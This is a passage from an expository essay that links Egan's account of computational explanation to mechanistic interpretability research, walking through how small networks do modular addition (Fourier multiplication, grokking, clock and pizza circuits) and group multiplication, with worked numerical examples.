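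Functions with different weights can share such a property. For example, a simplified classifier could take 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiply half of them by 1 and half by −1, and add the results to get a score. For pictures made of random pixels, the score is typically about 29 away from zero. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 1. But raising each pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.01, and lowering each of the others by the same amount, raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If a second classifier has the same weights for 60% of the pixels and opposite weights for the rest, the same change raises its score by 60 − 40 = 20.

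This calculation explains why a tiny targeted change can matter far more than random noise, and why the same change can affect several classifiers, but it doesn't show what any classifier represents. Real classifiers aren't simple sums, so it doesn't establish why they fail either. It does show that a mathematical explanation of shared errors could hold even when the classifiers have different weights.

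Facchin doubts that the ecological component could supply the explanation instead, because a classifier's only access to the world is its training data and the errors transfer even between classifiers trained on different data. But two different collections of cat photographs could well contain the same faint textures. Egan places robust correlations between features of the world and a system's internal structures in the ecological component, and the useful features described by Ilyas and colleagues seem to belong there. The puzzle is why a change that people can't see should make such a difference, so human judgements of similarity help to define it. However, as Egan told a critic on the Brains Blog, an explanation doesn't have to appeal to content just because the thing it explains is described in terms of content.

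### What the reply costs Egan

The reply defeats the counterexample by denying that anyone has a function-theoretic explanation of image classifiers, and that denial covers their successes as well as their mistakes. If nobody understands the function a classifier computes, nobody can cite it to explain how the classifier recognizes a tiger. Facchin points out that deep classifiers are among the best available models of how people classify what they see. Egan's strategy might therefore work for detecting edges and reaching for cups but not for recognizing objects. That would be a serious limit, because Egan calls the strategy pervasive in computational cognitive science.

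Rejecting step 2 also makes cognitive content harder to dismiss. According to Facchin, Egan allows such content to guide research on a device until someone works out which function the device computes. Facchin replies that cognitive content can't play this role in classifiers, because people already know the function. Anyone who rejects step 2 must also give up this reply, so cognitive content could be a temporary aid after all. But perhaps no well-understood function describes a whole classifier. In that case, an explanation in terms of tigers and textures might be the most illuminating one people ever have, and it would be odd to call that a temporary aid.

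Egan could respond that the algorithms, structures, processes and ecological component still explain the capacity, even if the function is unfamiliar. This is consistent, but it gives up the advantage Egan stresses most, that the theorist brings prior knowledge of the function to the system. Parts of a classifier might also compute functions people understand even though the whole doesn't, but how often that happens in large models is an empirical question.

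### Functions that fit only one task

Egan's remarks about Marcus's parser seem to conflict with the reply to Facchin. If a computational model can explain something with a function that has only a task-specific description, why can't the weight formula do the same?

Egan makes the concession while answering the charge that computational models show only how a brain might work. Egan replies that theorists can only begin with what they know. Marcus began with an LR(k) parser, a type taught in courses on parsing theory. Such a parser reads from left to right and can look at most k symbols ahead when deciding on a structure.

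People can use a parser's limit on looking ahead to predict its mistakes. In the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", "raced" seems at first to be the main verb, and the word that shows otherwise, "fell", comes four words later. A parser that had to decide the role of "raced" after seeing only the next two words could easily choose wrongly, as many readers do. If a theorist adds special rules for questions and commands but keeps the limit, the resulting function may have no name and no short description outside the theory of language, but the prediction about "raced" still holds, and parsing theory still explains it. If the theorist also lets the parser revise its decisions, people can no longer use the limit to predict or explain this mistake.

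A task-specific function can therefore still explain what a network does, to the extent that what people knew about the original function remains true after the changes. A large weight formula has no well-understood original, because training begins with random weights. The designers do know some things from the shape of the network, but those are true for any weights.

Making too many revisions is still risky. A rule that Marcus added to match an observation doesn't count as predicting that observation, just as the fourth coefficient in the doubling example didn't count as predicting the 8. A few additions are justified if they allow the function to predict many new sentences correctly, but if each new observation requires another rule, the theory is turning into a record of the data.

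Egan allows a computational description to be only approximately true, so a researcher who finds that a neuron's output closely follows a cosine can call it a cosine and accept some error. The researcher could instead add corrections to reduce the error, but with enough corrections to match the network exactly, the description would be no easier to understand than the weights.

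## How a small network adds modulo 113

The network that adds modulo 113 is far smaller than an image classifier, and researchers know much more about it. Nobody has found a well-understood function that describes a whole image classifier. Nanda and colleagues published the first detailed account of the modulo 113 network in 2023. Other researchers have since answered questions it left open, including how the neurons multiply and why training produces sines and cosines.

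### The network and its late improvement

The network is a one-layer transformer that takes three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads combine the lists for a and b, and 512 hidden neurons apply ReLU to the result. The network has about 227,000 weights and biases.

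Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, or about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each round of training, called an epoch, used all the training questions at once. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

The network soon answered every training question correctly, but for thousands of epochs it did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. Researchers still study it with almost the same set-up. For example, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, used the same 30% split and layer sizes, and included 113 among their three moduli.

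Memorized answers would not help with new questions, so by the end of training the network must have had a more general method.

### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the network's method Fourier multiplication. The network runs it in parallel for a handful of frequencies. For a frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it around a circle by the angle w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
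2. The attention heads and hidden neurons multiply these numbers in pairs, as in cos(wa) cos(wb), and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), following the two identities for adding angles.

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The output weights also add up the scores from the different frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

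The third step multiplies by cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are fixed numbers for each candidate, so the network can store them as weights. Only the second step multiplies two quantities that both change with the question, which is the hard part because no weighted sum can do it.

The network performs a Fourier transform only in a narrow sense. The transform multiplies a list by a wave and adds up the products. When the list is the one-hot vector for a, all but one of its entries are zero, so the sum is just cos(wa) or sin(wa). The network gets these values by looking up the column for a in its embedding matrix, which amounts to a few rows of the table of waves that defines the transform, mixed together across the 128 numbers. It contains nothing like the fast Fourier transform, the procedure that computers use to transform long lists efficiently. Researchers also apply the transform to the finished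 weights to interpret them, but that is part of their analysis, not the network's arithmetic.

### Adding 60 and 90

The network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the inputs are 60 and 90, the ordinary sum is 150, so the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

At frequency 14, each number n sits 14n places round a circle of 113 places. This puts 60 at place 49 (840 places, less seven full turns) and 90 at place 17. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and 0.586 and 0.811 for 90. The two identities then give

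cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.914)(0.586) − (0.405)(0.811) = −0.864

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.405)(0.586) + (−0.914)(0.811) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of place 66, which is where 37 sits at this frequency. Repeating the calculation for the other frequencies and giving all five equal weight produces these scores for the right answer and three wrong ones:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
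|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone hardly distinguishes 37, the right answer, from 45. They are 8 apart, and 8 steps of 14 places make 112, almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, 45 lands almost opposite 37. When the scores from all five frequencies are added, the strongest wrong answers are 53 and 21, each 16 away from 37, and they score 2.59. The right answer leads the runner-up by 0.0015 with one frequency and by 2.41 with five.

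The size of the lead matters because the network's probabilities depend on differences between logits. For the right answer to be a million times as likely as the runner-up, its logit must be 13.8 higher. With a single frequency, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 8,900 to achieve this. With five equal frequencies, it would have to multiply each by only 5.7. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours the second option. (In the trained network the five waves differ somewhat in strength, so its actual scores aren't exact multiples of those in the table.)

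### Evidence that the network works this way

The first clue to how the network adds was that its weights and activations are periodic. A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix showed only six of the 56 possible frequencies at a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used only five of those. The logits, treated as functions of a and b, could contain 12,769 combinations of waves, but only 20 were large. Those 20 were the products of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies.

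Nanda and colleagues then looked at the weights that lead from the neurons to the answers. These weights form a table with 113 rows and 512 columns. Such a table could contain up to 113 independent patterns, but this one contains essentially ten (its rank is about 10), which are the cosine and the sine of wc for each key frequency. When the researchers rebuilt the table from these ten patterns, the part left over was less than 0.55% of the size of the original.

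According to the algorithm, the neurons should supply each pattern with cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These formulas account for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten quantities the neurons actually supply. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. The researchers could adjust only the strengths of the five waves to fit more than 1.4 million logits, one for each possible answer to each question.

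Most individual neurons also follow a simple formula. Sines and cosines of a single key frequency, and products of two of them, account for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). The output weights are also separated by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group connect to the answers almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency.

A pattern in the weights could still be idle, so the researchers also used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's activity to see what the output depends on. This table shows how the loss changed:

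| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000241 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.000000248 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 0.000000055 |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten output patterns | 0.000000119 |
| Remove the neurons' activity along those ten patterns | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.000000072 |

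Without the ten patterns, the network's loss is higher than 4.73, the loss it would have if it gave all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not.

That damage is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that the network needs these waves to add. The improvements are weaker evidence. The network was already giving the right answers almost complete confidence, so its loss was tiny and even a 77% fall was a small change. The improvements do suggest that the parts of the network's activity the formula leaves out are mostly noise.

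Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies from these networks again made them worse than guessing, and removing everything else again lowered the loss.

### What happens during grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the key frequencies from each version's logits and measured the loss on the training questions. If the network had only memorized the answers, removing a few frequencies should hardly change the loss.

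For the first 1,400 epochs, the network hardly relied on the waves. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the key frequencies hurt its performance on memorized questions more and more, so it was gradually coming to rely on the waves for those questions. Its accuracy on unseen questions was still poor. Between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the loss on unseen questions suddenly fell.

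The researchers conclude that the network built its general method slowly, well before the jump. The jump came when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the general method on unseen questions. The researchers also found that a partly trained network did better on unseen questions when they kept only the key frequencies in its logits, which supports this conclusion.

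Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure toward simplicity never grokked. Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the questions generalized straight away, while those trained on 10% or 20% still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs.

*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about where the change takes place. In the small transformers it covers, attention is already important during memorization, and grokking recodes a circuit already spread across the network rather than moving the computation from one part to another.

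### How neurons multiply

The 2023 account showed that the products in the second step are present in the neurons' output, but it only partly explained how they get there. Attention produces some of them. In each head, the weight on a closely follows the formula

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants, and the weight on b is whatever remains out of 1. Suppose that β is 0 and that the head passes on cos(wa) from a and cos(wb) from b. Its output is then the average of the two plus α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))², and multiplying out the square gives −2α cos(wa) cos(wb), which is one of the products the algorithm needs.

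However, only two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two mainly amplify the waves from the embedding. The products for the remaining three frequencies have to come from the neurons, and a neuron can only add up its inputs and replace negative totals with 0. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda wrote that the team didn't fully understand some details of even this model.

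Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how neurons can do it. They studied a variant that adds modulo 59, in which attention always gives a and b equal weight. This prevents attention from multiplying anything, so the neurons have to do all of it. They receive averages such as

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

One factor is a wave that depends on a + b, but at half the frequency the algorithm needs. The other factor depends only on the difference between a and b, and is the same for every neuron in a frequency group. If we set that factor aside for now, the neurons have to turn a wave in (a + b)/2 into a wave in a + b.

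ReLU can double a frequency because it cuts off the bottom half of a wave. What is left is a row of bumps with flat stretches between them, and this shape is itself a sum of several waves:

ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + ½ cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t − …

The third term has twice the original frequency. The network has to keep that term and get rid of the rest.

It does so by using many neurons with different phases, where a phase is the amount by which a wave shifts to one side. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is double the input phase. The doubled wave also shifts by 2φ, so the contributions from that wave line up across all the neurons. The contributions from the constant and from the original wave point in different directions for different neurons, and they cancel. If the phases are spread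 evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm assigns to c. Students learn to estimate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and each neuron here supplies one rectangle.

A few rectangles are enough to approximate the integral. With five evenly spaced neurons, the right answer's score stays between about 0.63 and 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the exact integral. This helps explain how the five-neuron network for addition modulo 67 could be perfectly accurate even though its waves weren't quite cosines.

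### How well the integral fits

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons' output phases are almost exactly double their input phases, and the input phases are spread roughly evenly. The sums differ from the integrals by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, without testing every input. This is a harder test of understanding, since anyone can measure the error by brute force. The guaranteed limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to having no efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

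They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In another 27 networks, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. Among the 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the network-frequency pairs. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

When the factor that depends on a − b is close to 0, the neurons in that frequency group contribute almost nothing. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons compensate by also responding weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. The phase of this second wave makes it support the right answer just when the main wave is weak. As a result, the plain formula cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 98% of the variance in the logits, while a formula that includes the factor for a − b explains only 86%.

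The modulo-113 network uses attention to compute some of its products, so its neurons may not compute the same integral. But the doubled phase also appears in a much simpler design. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention-free network to add modulo 23. After training, each of its 512 neurons had a single frequency, the output phases were double the input phases, and the phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly.

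They then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining the network. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the neurons used the absolute value, square or fourth power of their inputs. It fell to about 4%, roughly chance level, when they used the unchanged input or its cube.

The account of frequency doubling predicts this result. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The x term is still a wave at the original frequency, and it cancels when the phases are evenly spread. The |x| term produces the doubled frequency. Squaring does too, because cos²t = ½ + ½ cos 2t. The cube of a cosine contains only the original frequency and three times that frequency, so cubing doesn't produce the doubled frequency the network needs.

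He and colleagues also proved what an ideal version of their network would output if its neurons squared their inputs and used every frequency equally. For inputs a and b, the logits are flat except for a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the highest peak is at 8 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 10. Cancellation between neurons doesn't remove the smaller peaks, but they're too low to change the network's answer.

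### Why training finds waves

Nobody put any trigonometry into the training, so the fact that waves can solve the problem doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described a precise explanation as an open problem, and offered a theory for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. Two analyses from 2026 go further.

The random weights that a neuron starts with contain some of every frequency. He and colleagues show that while the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently of all the others. Let α be the strength of a frequency in a neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the difference between the output phase and double the input phase. For a neuron that squares its input, the strengths change at the rates

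dα/dt ≈ 2Pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ Pα² cos D

where P is the modulus. Growth is fastest when D is 0, and training also pushes D toward 0, which explains the doubled phases.

The equations also show why one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. Because the strengths appear on the right-hand side, a stronger wave grows faster, so small initial differences widen. Suppose D is 0 for two frequencies in the same neuron, α is √2 times β for both, and one starts 20% stronger than the other. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown less than sixfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

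This analysis starts by writing the weights as sums of waves, which assumes that waves are the right thing to look at. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training questions instead. If a is 3, the answers for b = 0, 1, 2, ... are 3, 4, 5, ..., which are the values of b shifted by three places. Each value of a gives a different shift.

Shifting a wave around a circle changes its phase but not its frequency, while most other patterns change into something else when shifted. In linear algebra terms, the waves are eigenvectors shared by all the shifts. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are small, the data influence training mainly through these shifts. No shift turns one frequency into another, so each frequency develops separately, and the competition that He and colleagues describe can begin. If no frequency in a neuron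 grows fast enough to overcome weight decay, the neuron's weights shrink toward 0.

To test the theory, they took a 50-neuron network that adds modulo 7 and ran both their simplified equations and real training from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. The test was small, and with only three possible frequencies, guessing would be right about a third of the time.

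The same reasoning leads to a prediction for XOR applied to the binary digits of the numbers from 0 to 63. For this task, the patterns that survive every change of a are lists of 1s and −1s, known as the Hadamard basis, rather than sines and cosines. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the task and found neurons with that structure. This is better evidence than another success with modular addition, where researchers already knew what the weights would look like.

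Both theories describe two-layer networks without attention, and their derivations apply when the weights are small, which is mainly early in training. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim their approximation holds throughout training. Neither theory therefore derives the whole algorithm of the modulo-113 transformer. But if the transformer's neurons go through a similar competition, that would explain why one training run ended with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 while another run on the same task ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31.

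## Different circuits for the same sum, and for other operations

Networks trained on the same sums can use different frequencies and combine the waves in different ways. A circuit is the set of weights and neurons that together carry out one procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that small changes to a network's design cause it to learn a different circuit for modular addition. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the circuits really differ, and similar disputes have arisen over networks that combine permutations or multiply.

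### Adding angles and averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In the networks they analyzed most closely, the embedding places each number on several circles, and the output weights compare the result with each candidate answer. The networks differ in what happens between these two steps.

A clock circuit adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their sines and cosines. This is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described for the modulo-113 network, and it gives candidate c the score

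cos(w(a + b − c))

A pizza circuit averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the average of the points for 1 and 3 o'clock lies in the direction of 2. The average of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the average of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and their averages all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by identifying the line nearest the average. The points nearest a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, as in a pizza.

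The average points at half the summed angle, w(a + b)/2, or directly away from it. The circuit therefore has to double the angle, which also merges the two opposite slices. Neurons with ReLU can do this by computing absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. (The two are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. At 22.5 degrees, the first is 0.54 and the second 0.71.) The resulting score is

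|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance from the average to the centre, which is 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock and 0.5 for 12 and 4. For 11 and 5, which also add up to 4, it is 0, because the two points are on opposite sides of the clock and their average is the centre, which lies on every line. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and a single pizza often gets them wrong.

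Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

Each circle in the pizza network also had a companion with twice the frequency. On the clock face, doubling the frequency moves both 11 and 5 to 10 o'clock, so their average is also there. The companion circuit gives its highest score to the answer directly opposite, 4. But the companions contributed little to the finished network and reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own.

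### When each circuit appears

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to sort networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. In a pizza circuit, only the average of the embeddings matters, so the responses are the same. In a clock circuit, the effect of changing a depends on b. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for their typical pizza network and 33% for their typical clock network.

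Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of these scores among questions with the same difference by the spread among all questions. The pizza network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17, because the difference determined most of the variation in its scores, and the clock network had one of 0.85.

A clock circuit has to multiply waves from a by waves from b, and attention can do this. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the influence of attention using a setting called the attention rate. At a rate of 0, attention always gives a and b equal weight, and at 1 it works as in an ordinary transformer. Low rates produced mostly pizza circuits and high rates mostly clock circuits, with some apparent mixtures in between. Wider networks needed a higher rate to form clock circuits. Zhong and colleagues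 suggest that extra width helps the layers of neurons more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

Most of the trained networks fell outside this comparison. About a third (34%) of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Some embeddings formed a line or a curve in three dimensions, and nobody has worked out in detail how those networks add. The criterion for a circle was strict, though. Each of the embedding's four main directions had to follow a single wave almost perfectly, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would have failed.

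### Doubts about the clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different circuits. They studied the signals entering the neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If a clock circuit had already added the angles, the signals for a single frequency would form a ring. In both networks, they formed a filled disc, as averages of points on a ring do.

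They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs made each neuron respond most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, these were usually inputs with a close to b on the circle, as expected from averaging. They conclude that the clock circuit is theoretically possible but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. When they repeated the gradient symmetricity test, the statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.77. A distance of 0 would mean no difference, and their two most dissimilar designs were 1.35 apart. In the text they call the distance between the transformers small, but in their table they label this one a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, the gap was only 0.21. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary transformers received waves in a + b, so attention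 had done some of the multiplying. The modulo-113 network is a similar mixture.

A diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise, comes closer to a pure clock. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. When each letter had only one picture, products such as cos(wa) sin(wb) had largely replaced the separate waves in a and b before the neurons applied their non-linear function. The products also appeared in the combinations that the identities for adding angles require. How much of the multiplication attention does seems to depend on the network's design.

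### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both circuits. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which applies to numbers that share no factors, such as 7 and 13. Their product is 91, and any number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. One can therefore add two numbers modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7, adding their remainders modulo 13, and finding the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

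Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus form a coset. A wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With a modulus of 6, the frequency-2 cosine is 1 at 0 and 3 and −0.5 everywhere else. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a neuron with this wave responds only to 0 and 3, the multiples of 3.

A prime modulus has no exact cosets apart from single numbers and the whole set. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Moving from a modulus of 6 to 7 shows the difference:

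| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 6, frequency 2 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | – |
| Modulus 7, frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Modulus 7, frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 7, the frequency-2 neuron responds to 0, 3 and 4, most strongly to 0. The frequency-3 neuron responds to 0, 2 and 5. Only 0 is in both groups, so if both neurons respond, the number is 0. According to McCracken and colleagues, a network adds in this way, using each frequency to narrow down the answer. Clock and pizza circuits do this differently, but both follow the same general procedure.

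The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus of n and gives them equal weight. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6 (δ = 0.1) when the modulus is 113, and eight are enough when it is 1,130. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so making the modulus ten times larger adds only about two.

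The experiments support this. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy across many training settings. Transformers with several layers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer. For a modulus of 66, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

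Part of this account is a new description of something researchers already knew. Under its central theorem, neurons respond only on approximate cosets or, in later layers, on combinations of them. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, and they credit the short proof to their "very powerful definition". Once we know that a network's neurons follow waves, we learn nothing more about that network from the theorem. They also place the account at Marr's computational level, above the level of algorithms.

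However, the logarithmic growth and the preference for exact cosets are real discoveries, because neither follows from the definition and the experiments could have contradicted both. The theory also doesn't explain one exception. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no embedding matrix learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces that number so much.

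A description that fits more networks predicts less about each one. The pizza formula predicts that a network using it will struggle to add numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem doesn't predict this weakness, because it also describes clock networks, which don't have it.

### A dispute about shuffling

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each of them. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

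Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this group and others and proposed a general version of the clock. This version uses representations, which assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix for c. The score is a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

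In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part of the logits lowered the loss on test questions by 70%. However, different networks used different representations, and they concluded that networks share a general method but not the specific circuits.

Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task but disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about which algorithm the network learns. In their account, each neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. For five objects, a typical coset contains every rearrangement that moves one chosen object to one chosen place. The neuron is inactive when the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset and otherwise fires, which favours the candidates outside it. Many such tests together leave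 only the right answer.

A good fit to the traces can't settle this dispute, because counting cosets can produce the same numbers. For the larger of the two representations in the main network, the trace for a candidate is the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and wrong answers score at most 2 because a rearrangement can't misplace exactly one object. A circuit that checked each object separately and added up the matches would give scores 1 higher, without multiplying any matrices. According to *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, a LessWrong post about the dispute, Stander and colleagues make a similar argument.

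Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two sides by finding that the neurons' weights follow the corners of a shape such as a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each way of shuffling the tetrahedron's four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the solid, which a matrix can describe. These matrices form a representation, and the movements that take one corner to a particular place form a coset. For five objects, the shape is a four-dimensional version of the tetrahedron with five corners. Both earlier groups had therefore described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

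Their account also explains why networks learn one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of corners in the representation's shape. The common representation's shape has five corners, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the rare one's has ten corners and needs 100.

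Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to use them to prove that a network is accurate without checking every question. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should allow a shorter proof. They trained 100 networks on the five-object group. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every question. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, though Wu and colleagues warn that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

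The earlier evidence from interventions was weaker than it looked. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and found effects consistent with the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network they knew that explanation couldn't fit, and found effects in the same direction.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Networks can also learn modular multiplication. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, two studies from 2024 found that it requires all the frequencies, not just a few, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. But the paper shows that the waves become clear when the numbers are reordered.

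Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for a prime modulus. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which are all the numbers except 0. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 3 that gives it:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
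| Cosine wave of the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

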